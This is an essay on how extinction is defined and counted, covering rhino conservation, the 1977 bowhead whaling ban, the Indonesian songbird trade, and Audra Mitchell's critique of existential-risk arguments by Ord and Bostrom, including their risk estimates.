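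Southern Africa's rhinos complicate the simple claim that capitalism causes extinction. Despite warnings that the rhino is about to disappear, the number of privately managed rhinos has increased. Some other charismatic animals have also become more numerous in parts of Africa where tourism and private conservation make them profitable, even though the continent's wildlife is generally declining. Anyone who blames capitalism for extinction therefore has to explain why capitalism destroys some populations and increases others. Büscher suggests that the two are connected, because the general decline lets those who control the remaining pockets of wildlife profit from them. A count of private rhinos would show only the increase, and would leave out Lerato Thakholi's finding, summarised by Büscher, that private conservation in South Africa in practice values the lives of Black workers less than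 those of rhinos.

Beliefs about extinction are also part of this history. Büscher draws on the historian David Sepkoski, who found that Victorians tended to see extinction as the fair result of competition. Imperialists used this belief to justify enslaving and killing Indigenous peoples. The belief suited the economic order of the time and helped that order spread, so there may be no general answer to whether the belief or the economic order came first.

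O'Key's charge does not fit Mitchell well, since Theriault and Mitchell explicitly blame colonial and capitalist systems. O'Key also uses Mitchell's work against extinction studies. Mitchell retold Anishinaabe stories in which deer withdraw when hunters take more than they need, and return only when people keep their side of a treaty. Picturing extinction as something that happens to passive animals leaves out such accounts. The stories also suggest a different kind of cause, a broken agreement, which is neither just an attitude nor an economic system.

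### Can a species count guide policy?

In June 1977 the scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, reviewed the state of the bowhead, an Arctic whale. Åman (2024), in *On the edges of extinction*, uses the commission's records to reconstruct the dispute that followed. The committee estimated that bowheads in the Bering and Okhotsk Seas were down to 6–10% of their 1850 numbers. It also worried that Alaskan whalers were striking and then losing more whales than before, and it recommended a complete ban. A few weeks later the IWC voted 16 to 0 to remove the exemption that had allowed Indigenous people to hunt bowheads.

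The ban fell mainly on the Iñupiat and Yupiit whalers of Alaska's North Slope, whom the IWC had not consulted. Nine whaling captains formed the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission and pressed the United States to object. At a special meeting that December, the IWC allowed them 18 strikes or 12 landed whales, compared with the estimated 106 whales they had struck the previous spring.

The captains suspected that there were more bowheads than the IWC believed. In 1978 the US delegation, working with North Slope representatives, presented results from an expanded monitoring programme in Alaska that showed the captains were right. After long negotiations the IWC voted to reinstate the hunt, though with much smaller quotas than the villages were used to.

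The case is a poor argument against counting, because the count was wrong and a better one helped the whalers recover their hunt. The whalers did not ask the IWC to ignore numbers, and according to their representative, Edwardsen, they invested about $300,000 in further research. A figure such as "6 to 10% of the 1850 population" also depends on two estimates, one for a time long before modern surveys, and an error in either changes it.

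Even a perfect count of the whales would not have settled who should set the quota, or how to weigh a risk to the whales against the needs of a village. Edwardsen, the first representative of an Indigenous whaling community to address an IWC meeting, told the delegates that the real danger to bowheads was the petrochemical industry, and asked conservationists for equal concern for his own people. Forty years later another North Slope representative, Crawford Patkotak, told the IWC that his people's food supply and way of life came under threat every six years, when the quota period ended.

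Åman concludes that the IWC is trying to prevent a future extinction while the whalers already live with the effects of one. They have lost access to whales and have fewer chances to pass on what they know. The harm was real, but calling it extinction obscures the choice the IWC had to make. In 1977 the immediate harm came from the ban, since there were still whales to hunt. If the bowhead had been close to disappearing, a ban might have been the only way to preserve any relationship with it.

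The choice of measure matters even when the data are good. Büscher cites a warning by Turnhout and Purvis against making the extinction rate the single target of biodiversity policy. Extinctions are hard to prove and come at the end of a long decline, so governments would often act too late. The Red List is less open to this objection because its categories also reflect earlier declines.

The trade in Asian songbirds, which the IUCN declared a crisis in 2017, raises a different problem. In *Rethinking extinction “crises”*, Fiennes, Hardianto and colleagues (2024) studied how people in Indonesia saw it. They interviewed 16 people from conservation organisations and universities, held focus groups in five cities with 57 participants, including police, conservation and quarantine officials, and visited nine bird markets.

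Many of the officials asked, "What crisis?" One said the area had around 500 protected birds, too many to remember. The white-rumped shama, a popular songbird, has vanished from most of its Indonesian range, but it is so common in the markets that few buyers would guess it was in trouble. Many of the birds on sale come from breeders, and sellers can pass off wild birds as captive-bred.

Several interviewees said that when one species becomes scarce, trappers switch to another. Lemon-bellied white-eyes were sold in large numbers after Sangkar white-eyes became hard to find, and grey-cheeked bulbuls were sold in place of straw-headed bulbuls, which are better singers. Fiennes and colleagues think this substitution helps explain why so few extinctions have resulted from the trade. An earlier global review found 294 reports of extinctions linked to wildlife trade, 34 of them involving wild birds,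 but none yet from the songbird trade.

Here, unlike in the bowhead case, correcting the count would not be enough. Officials could know exactly how many Sangkar white-eyes were left, protect them all, and still push trappers on to the next species. They would do better to regulate whole groups of birds that buyers treat as interchangeable, although they would still have to count each species to notice trappers switching from one to another.

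Fiennes and colleagues apply Mitchell's article directly. They argue that conservationists' attention to rare birds turns the common ones into "unloved subjects of extinction". An interviewee described watching someone spray-paint a cage of munias, which are small, cheap birds, and seeing a fifth of them die within five minutes. "Subjects of extinction" is a stretch for species that are not threatened, but the phrase describes animals whose suffering a list of threatened species would miss.

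The researchers did not formally interview trappers, traders or birdkeepers, so their account of these groups' motives is mostly second-hand. They suggest speaking of an "Asian Songbird Challenge" instead of a crisis, but admit that a new name will not settle the disagreement. More practically, they propose working with birdkeepers and promoting captive breeding, but one interviewee said that beginners usually start with a wild bird because it is cheaper.

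## Mitchell's criticism of existential-risk thinking

Mitchell has also written about human extinction and about researchers who consider preventing it one of the most important things anyone can do.

### The case for preventing human extinction

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable future development. The second half covers disasters that people survive, such as an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

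The philosopher Toby Ord argues for giving these risks high priority in the book *The Precipice* (2020). *In Optimism Lies Urgency* (Hazel, 2020) summarizes the reasoning for this view. People matter equally no matter when they live. If nothing goes badly wrong, many more people will live in the future than are alive now. What people do today can affect whether those future people exist and how they live. Anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should therefore make sure that those people exist and don't live in a dystopia.

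Mammal species last about a million years on average. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so they would have about 800,000 left if they lasted as long as the average mammal species. If ten billion people were born in each of those 8,000 centuries, there would be 80 trillion future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then save 800 billion future lives on average, about a hundred times the present population.

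Bostrom goes much further, claiming that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would be worth a hundred billion times a billion present lives. This requires about 10⁴⁰ future lives. At ten billion births a century, they would take 10³² years to produce on Earth, but the brightening sun will make the planet uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Unlike the smaller calculation, Bostrom's therefore depends on humans or their successors spreading far into space. Ord is also more restrained. He says that protecting humanity's future "could be" one of the best ways to do good, and warns colleagues not to be fanatical about it.

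Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, assuming that people make some effort to prevent it. Natural causes contribute almost nothing to this total. Researchers have used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Most of Ord's total comes from new technology, with 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence (AI) that does not share human values and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

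ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins regard such figures as partly guesswork. Other researchers call extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely but don't rule it out. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, but by one estimate, which other modellers dispute, it could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine.

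The loss of other species is also unlikely to cause human extinction. Kareiva and Carranza, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, argue that civilisation would survive unless something as extreme as a 90% loss of biodiversity occurred. Someone who cared only about human survival could let every threatened species on the Red List die out without expecting humans to die out as well.

### Extinction and death

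Mitchell (2016), in *Is IR going extinct?*, discusses the literature on existential risk and the evidence for a sixth mass extinction. IR stands for International Relations, the academic study of politics between states. Martin Wight, one of its most influential theorists, called international theory "the theory of survival", and Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, finds that most later schools also prioritize survival. Mitchell argues that the field has no framework for extinction and so treats it as a "superlative of death", or death on the largest possible scale. Mitchell considers this a category mistake because extinction is a different kind of thing from death.

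Whether a species is extinct depends on whether another generation follows, which a death toll alone doesn't determine. Two examples from ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, who use them for other purposes, help to show this. A disease that made everyone infertile would end the human species even if every living person died peacefully in old age. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the Indigenous population, but the species survived.

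Mitchell treats life and death as "ontic" matters, which in the philosopher Martin Heidegger's vocabulary means that they concern particular beings. Extinction is instead an ontological matter, concerning what it is to be at all, and Mitchell describes it in terms of "be(com)ing and negation". It removes what exists and also what might have developed from it. Rolston makes a similar point about species with the word "superkilling", although the word still presents extinction as a kind of killing.

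The article came out in the same year as *Beyond Biodiversity and Species*, so it is not a later application of that work to humans. The idea is older, since Mitchell's 2014 note on the radio discussion with van Dooren lists the difference between extinction and death as one of the topics.

The accusation fits some nuclear strategists better than it fits Ord. Considine quotes Herman Kahn, who thought that surviving a nuclear war would mean keeping "a reasonable facsimile of a Russian or American standard of living". Bostrom and Ord distinguish extinction from mass death, since they think extinction would be so bad mainly because of the future it would cut off. But they still describe the loss chiefly in terms of the lives and achievements of humans or their descendants, which they can add up and compare with other losses.

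Mitchell wants to think beyond the human, and draws on philosophers of the "inhuman", which roughly means whatever exists without regard to people and could go on without them. Quentin Meillassoux starts from the fact that scientists can date events older than life on Earth, and argues that reality does not depend on anyone's experience of it. Jean-François Lyotard asked what would happen to thought after the sun dies. On this scale, a politics that aims only at survival must eventually fail. Ord hopes that people will settle other planets, but even he imagines a limit, perhaps when the last stars die.

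*Is IR going extinct?* proposes, instead of survival, a cosmopolitics with an "ethics of gratitude", open to new worlds "even in the face of finitude". The gratitude is presumably Nigel Clark's idea of being grateful to the Earth for the gift of human existence.

### Does the argument weaken the case for prevention?

In the passages that Considine quotes, Mitchell asks International Relations to give up the imperative to preserve "at all costs" the "currently existing norms and modes of human life". This is compatible with wanting people to survive, although talk of welcoming new worlds could sound like an invitation to accept human extinction.

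Planet Politics, a 2016 manifesto that Mitchell wrote with Anthony Burke, Stefanie Fishel and others, urges readers to face "the true terror of this moment" and describes a future of flooded cities and dying oceans. *After the end of the world?* (Chipato and Chandler, 2023) quotes the manifesto's warning that "we cannot survive" without accepting how enmeshed the world is.

Calling extinction something other than death doesn't make it less bad, either. If it destroys possibilities as well as lives, people have more reason to prevent it. Anyone who died in an engineered pandemic would still be harmed in the ordinary way, whatever else the pandemic ended. Gratitude also seems to be a reason for prevention, since people usually try to look after a gift they are grateful for.

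Mitchell's argument does count against the idea that preventing extinction justifies any means. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite writers, including Bostrom himself, who worry that such high stakes could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian government. Considine's work on nuclear weapons describes how governments already accept enormous dangers for the sake of survival. They protect the state by threatening a war that could destroy it and much of the world. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if "the very survival of a State" were at stake. But Mitchell's argument gives astronomers no reason to stop tracking asteroids, since their work threatens nobody.

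It is less clear which "norms and modes of human life" people should be ready to lose. Governments that dismantled their nuclear arsenals would give up an established norm, and everyone would probably be safer. A collapse of food supplies would also end many present ways of living, but by starving people. An ethic that welcomes new worlds needs a way to tell these changes apart, which gratitude doesn't provide.

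### Whose world is ending?

By 2020 Mitchell was writing less about the nature of being and more about colonial history. Theriault and Mitchell ask who is dying and whom writers mean by "we". They also object to the pleasure readers take in scenes of mass extinction, and borrow the phrase "apocalypse porn" for writing that lets people enjoy the end times from a safe distance and imagine themselves among the few survivors. They argue that such stories also reinforce an old colonial belief that Indigenous peoples, wolves, bison and others are bound to disappear. Readers who believe this may not notice that many of these peoples and animals have survived attempts to wipe them out and are recovering.

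Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, direct a similar criticism at popular and academic writing on human extinction and global catastrophic risks. They argue that its authors' real concern is "securing white futures", and not the future in general. Against this they set the futurisms of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour, which imagine fairer futures. (Afrofuturist music, such as Sun Ra's, is a well-known example of the wider tradition.)

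This is partly a claim about motives, which are hard to establish from what people write. Hazel reports that Ord has promised to live on £18,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and has given away more than a quarter of his earnings. That suggests self-interest is a poor explanation of his work, though it doesn't show that his picture of the future is impartial. Most of the dangers on his list would also threaten people regardless of race. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite arguments that a few countries, mostly in the global North, are responsible for the risks of nuclear weapons and advanced AI, while countries everywhere bear them. That gives people in the global South a reason to demand more prevention.

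The criticism is stronger against the second half of Bostrom's definition, because whether humanity has lost its potential for "desirable" development depends on what someone desires, while whether everyone is dead is a factual question. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the criticism that Bostrom's ideas of a good future draw heavily on transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, and that most people today probably don't share them.

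The definition also leaves out disasters that end a people's world without threatening the species. In the epidemics in the Americas, whole societies lost most of their members, but by Bostrom's definition this was probably not an existential catastrophe, because humanity's prospects as a whole survived. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, A. J. Hudson describes a family and colleagues in the climate justice movement who grew up in "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". Hudson still takes the present danger seriously and sees it as the result of the same recklessness that destroyed those earlier worlds.

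Hazel expects readers to resist Ord's use of "we" more than his arithmetic, and invents a reader called Ann to make the objection. Ann studies postcolonial theory and distrusts calls to arms on behalf of humanity because colonisers used to make them. Hazel's imagined Ord answers that moral progress takes time, and that there is a one in six chance of having no more time. He knows that humanity is divided, but asks Ann to imagine it acting together.

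This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he has overlooked inequality, but it leaves open who would speak for the united humanity and who would pay for its protection. Hazel adds a point that might move Ann more. Billionaires are building bunkers, so the apocalypse probably wouldn't treat everyone equally.

### From extinction to conservation

In *Revenant Ecologies* (2023), Mitchell extends the criticism to conservation, arguing that extinction is an expression of global structures of violence, including colonialism, racism and ableism, and that many conservation efforts make that violence worse. In place of biodiversity, Mitchell proposes "(bio)plurality", which concerns irreplaceable relationships and the conditions that let different forms of life thrive together. Mitchell uses "revenance" to mean the return of lives and ways of living that this violence has suppressed.

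Fibisan (2024), reviewing the book for *Green Letters*, highlights an objection to seeing extinction as "megadeath". This view treats extinction as something that simply happens to living things, when often somebody is doing it to them. In 2016 Mitchell had objected that comparing extinction with death mistakes what kind of event it is. The newer objection is political, because violence, unlike a death from natural causes, usually has a perpetrator.

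Mitchell thinks the usual terms miss part of the harm done by the killing of the *qimmit*, the sled dogs of the Inuit. Duffy (2024), in a review for *Environment and Security*, explains that the systematic killing also attacked the dogs' kinship with Inuit people and an entire way of life. According to Duffy, international definitions of genocide and ecocide cannot capture this, so Mitchell judges the killings by local norms. A species count would also miss this harm, since killing every one of these dogs would not have made a species extinct.

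Duffy also praises the book's criticism of Half-Earth, the biologist Edward O. Wilson's proposal to set aside half the planet for nature. Parts of 30x30, the international target of protecting 30% of land and sea by 2030, are based on similar thinking. Critics fear that governments will remove already marginalised communities from places that scientists consider rich in species. Mitchell links this danger to emergency thinking, because people who believe time is running out may accept injustices they would otherwise reject.

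Both reviewers admire the book. Duffy calls it one of the best she has read on conservation, and Fibisan's only real complaint is that it could have explored ideas about bodies and their connections with other beings more deeply. Neither asks what conservationists should do when time really is short, as it is for an animal with a few dozen survivors. Governments can act quickly without evicting anyone, for example by banning a poison such as diclofenac. The risk Mitchell describes seems to come from making decisions without the people affected, which officials can also do when there is no rush.

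### Apocalypse from below

Mitchell and Chaudhury's article has become part of a wider argument about whether talk of the end of the world is bad for politics. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, cites it among works by green thinkers who believe such talk leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to climate change. These thinkers fear that people who think catastrophe is inevitable will give up, while those who think they can stop it will accept surveillance or military intervention.

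Davidson agrees that the idea is dangerous but wants to keep it, and compares it with war. Just war theorists consider war terrible but sometimes necessary, so they judge each war by its causes, conduct and consequences. Davidson applies the same tests to movements that invoke the end of the world. Consequences can rule a movement out immediately, as they do for Nazis and for colonisers who planned genocide. Otherwise Davidson gives most weight to causes, and above all to who is speaking. Oppressed people can use apocalyptic visions to understand their situation and discover new possibilities, which visions from the powerful don't do, so Davidson considers an apocalypse "from below" defensible.

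Davidson's test mainly separates what Mitchell and Chaudhury attack from what they admire, rather than rebutting them. The futurisms they recommend would mostly count as visions from below, as would Hudson's essay. But the test is for political movements and does not show whether a warning is true. If astronomers at a wealthy university found an asteroid on course for Earth, their social position would be no reason to doubt the orbit they calculated, though it would be a reason to watch how they used the news.

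Chipato and Chandler raise a different doubt about the better futures that scholars hope to find among the oppressed. They cite Mitchell and Chaudhury's article as an example of work that celebrates a world of many worlds. Such scholars often say that the apocalypse has already happened to colonised and enslaved peoples, whose skill at surviving it can guide everyone else. Chipato and Chandler object that people developed these skills under domination. They argue that treating the skills as the beginning of a new world can make constant adaptation to insecurity look like freedom and leave the existing order in place.

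They compare their position with that of Marx, who did not regard working-class life under capitalism as a model for the future and wanted to abolish the conditions that produced it. Drawing on a sceptical strand of Black studies, they call their alternative the "Black Horizon". It requires people to dismantle the present antiblack world before they imagine a better one. (By ending this world they mean ending a social order, not the human species.)

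Their warning is useful when admiration for people's resilience is used as an excuse to leave them in danger. It could also apply to Mitchell's idea of revenance, if readers take the survival of Indigenous ways of life to mean that less needs to change. But as a general rule, it would exclude too much. When people in Arnhem Land stop hunting flying foxes until their numbers recover, they are relying on an existing practice, and it helps the animals without modernity having to end first.
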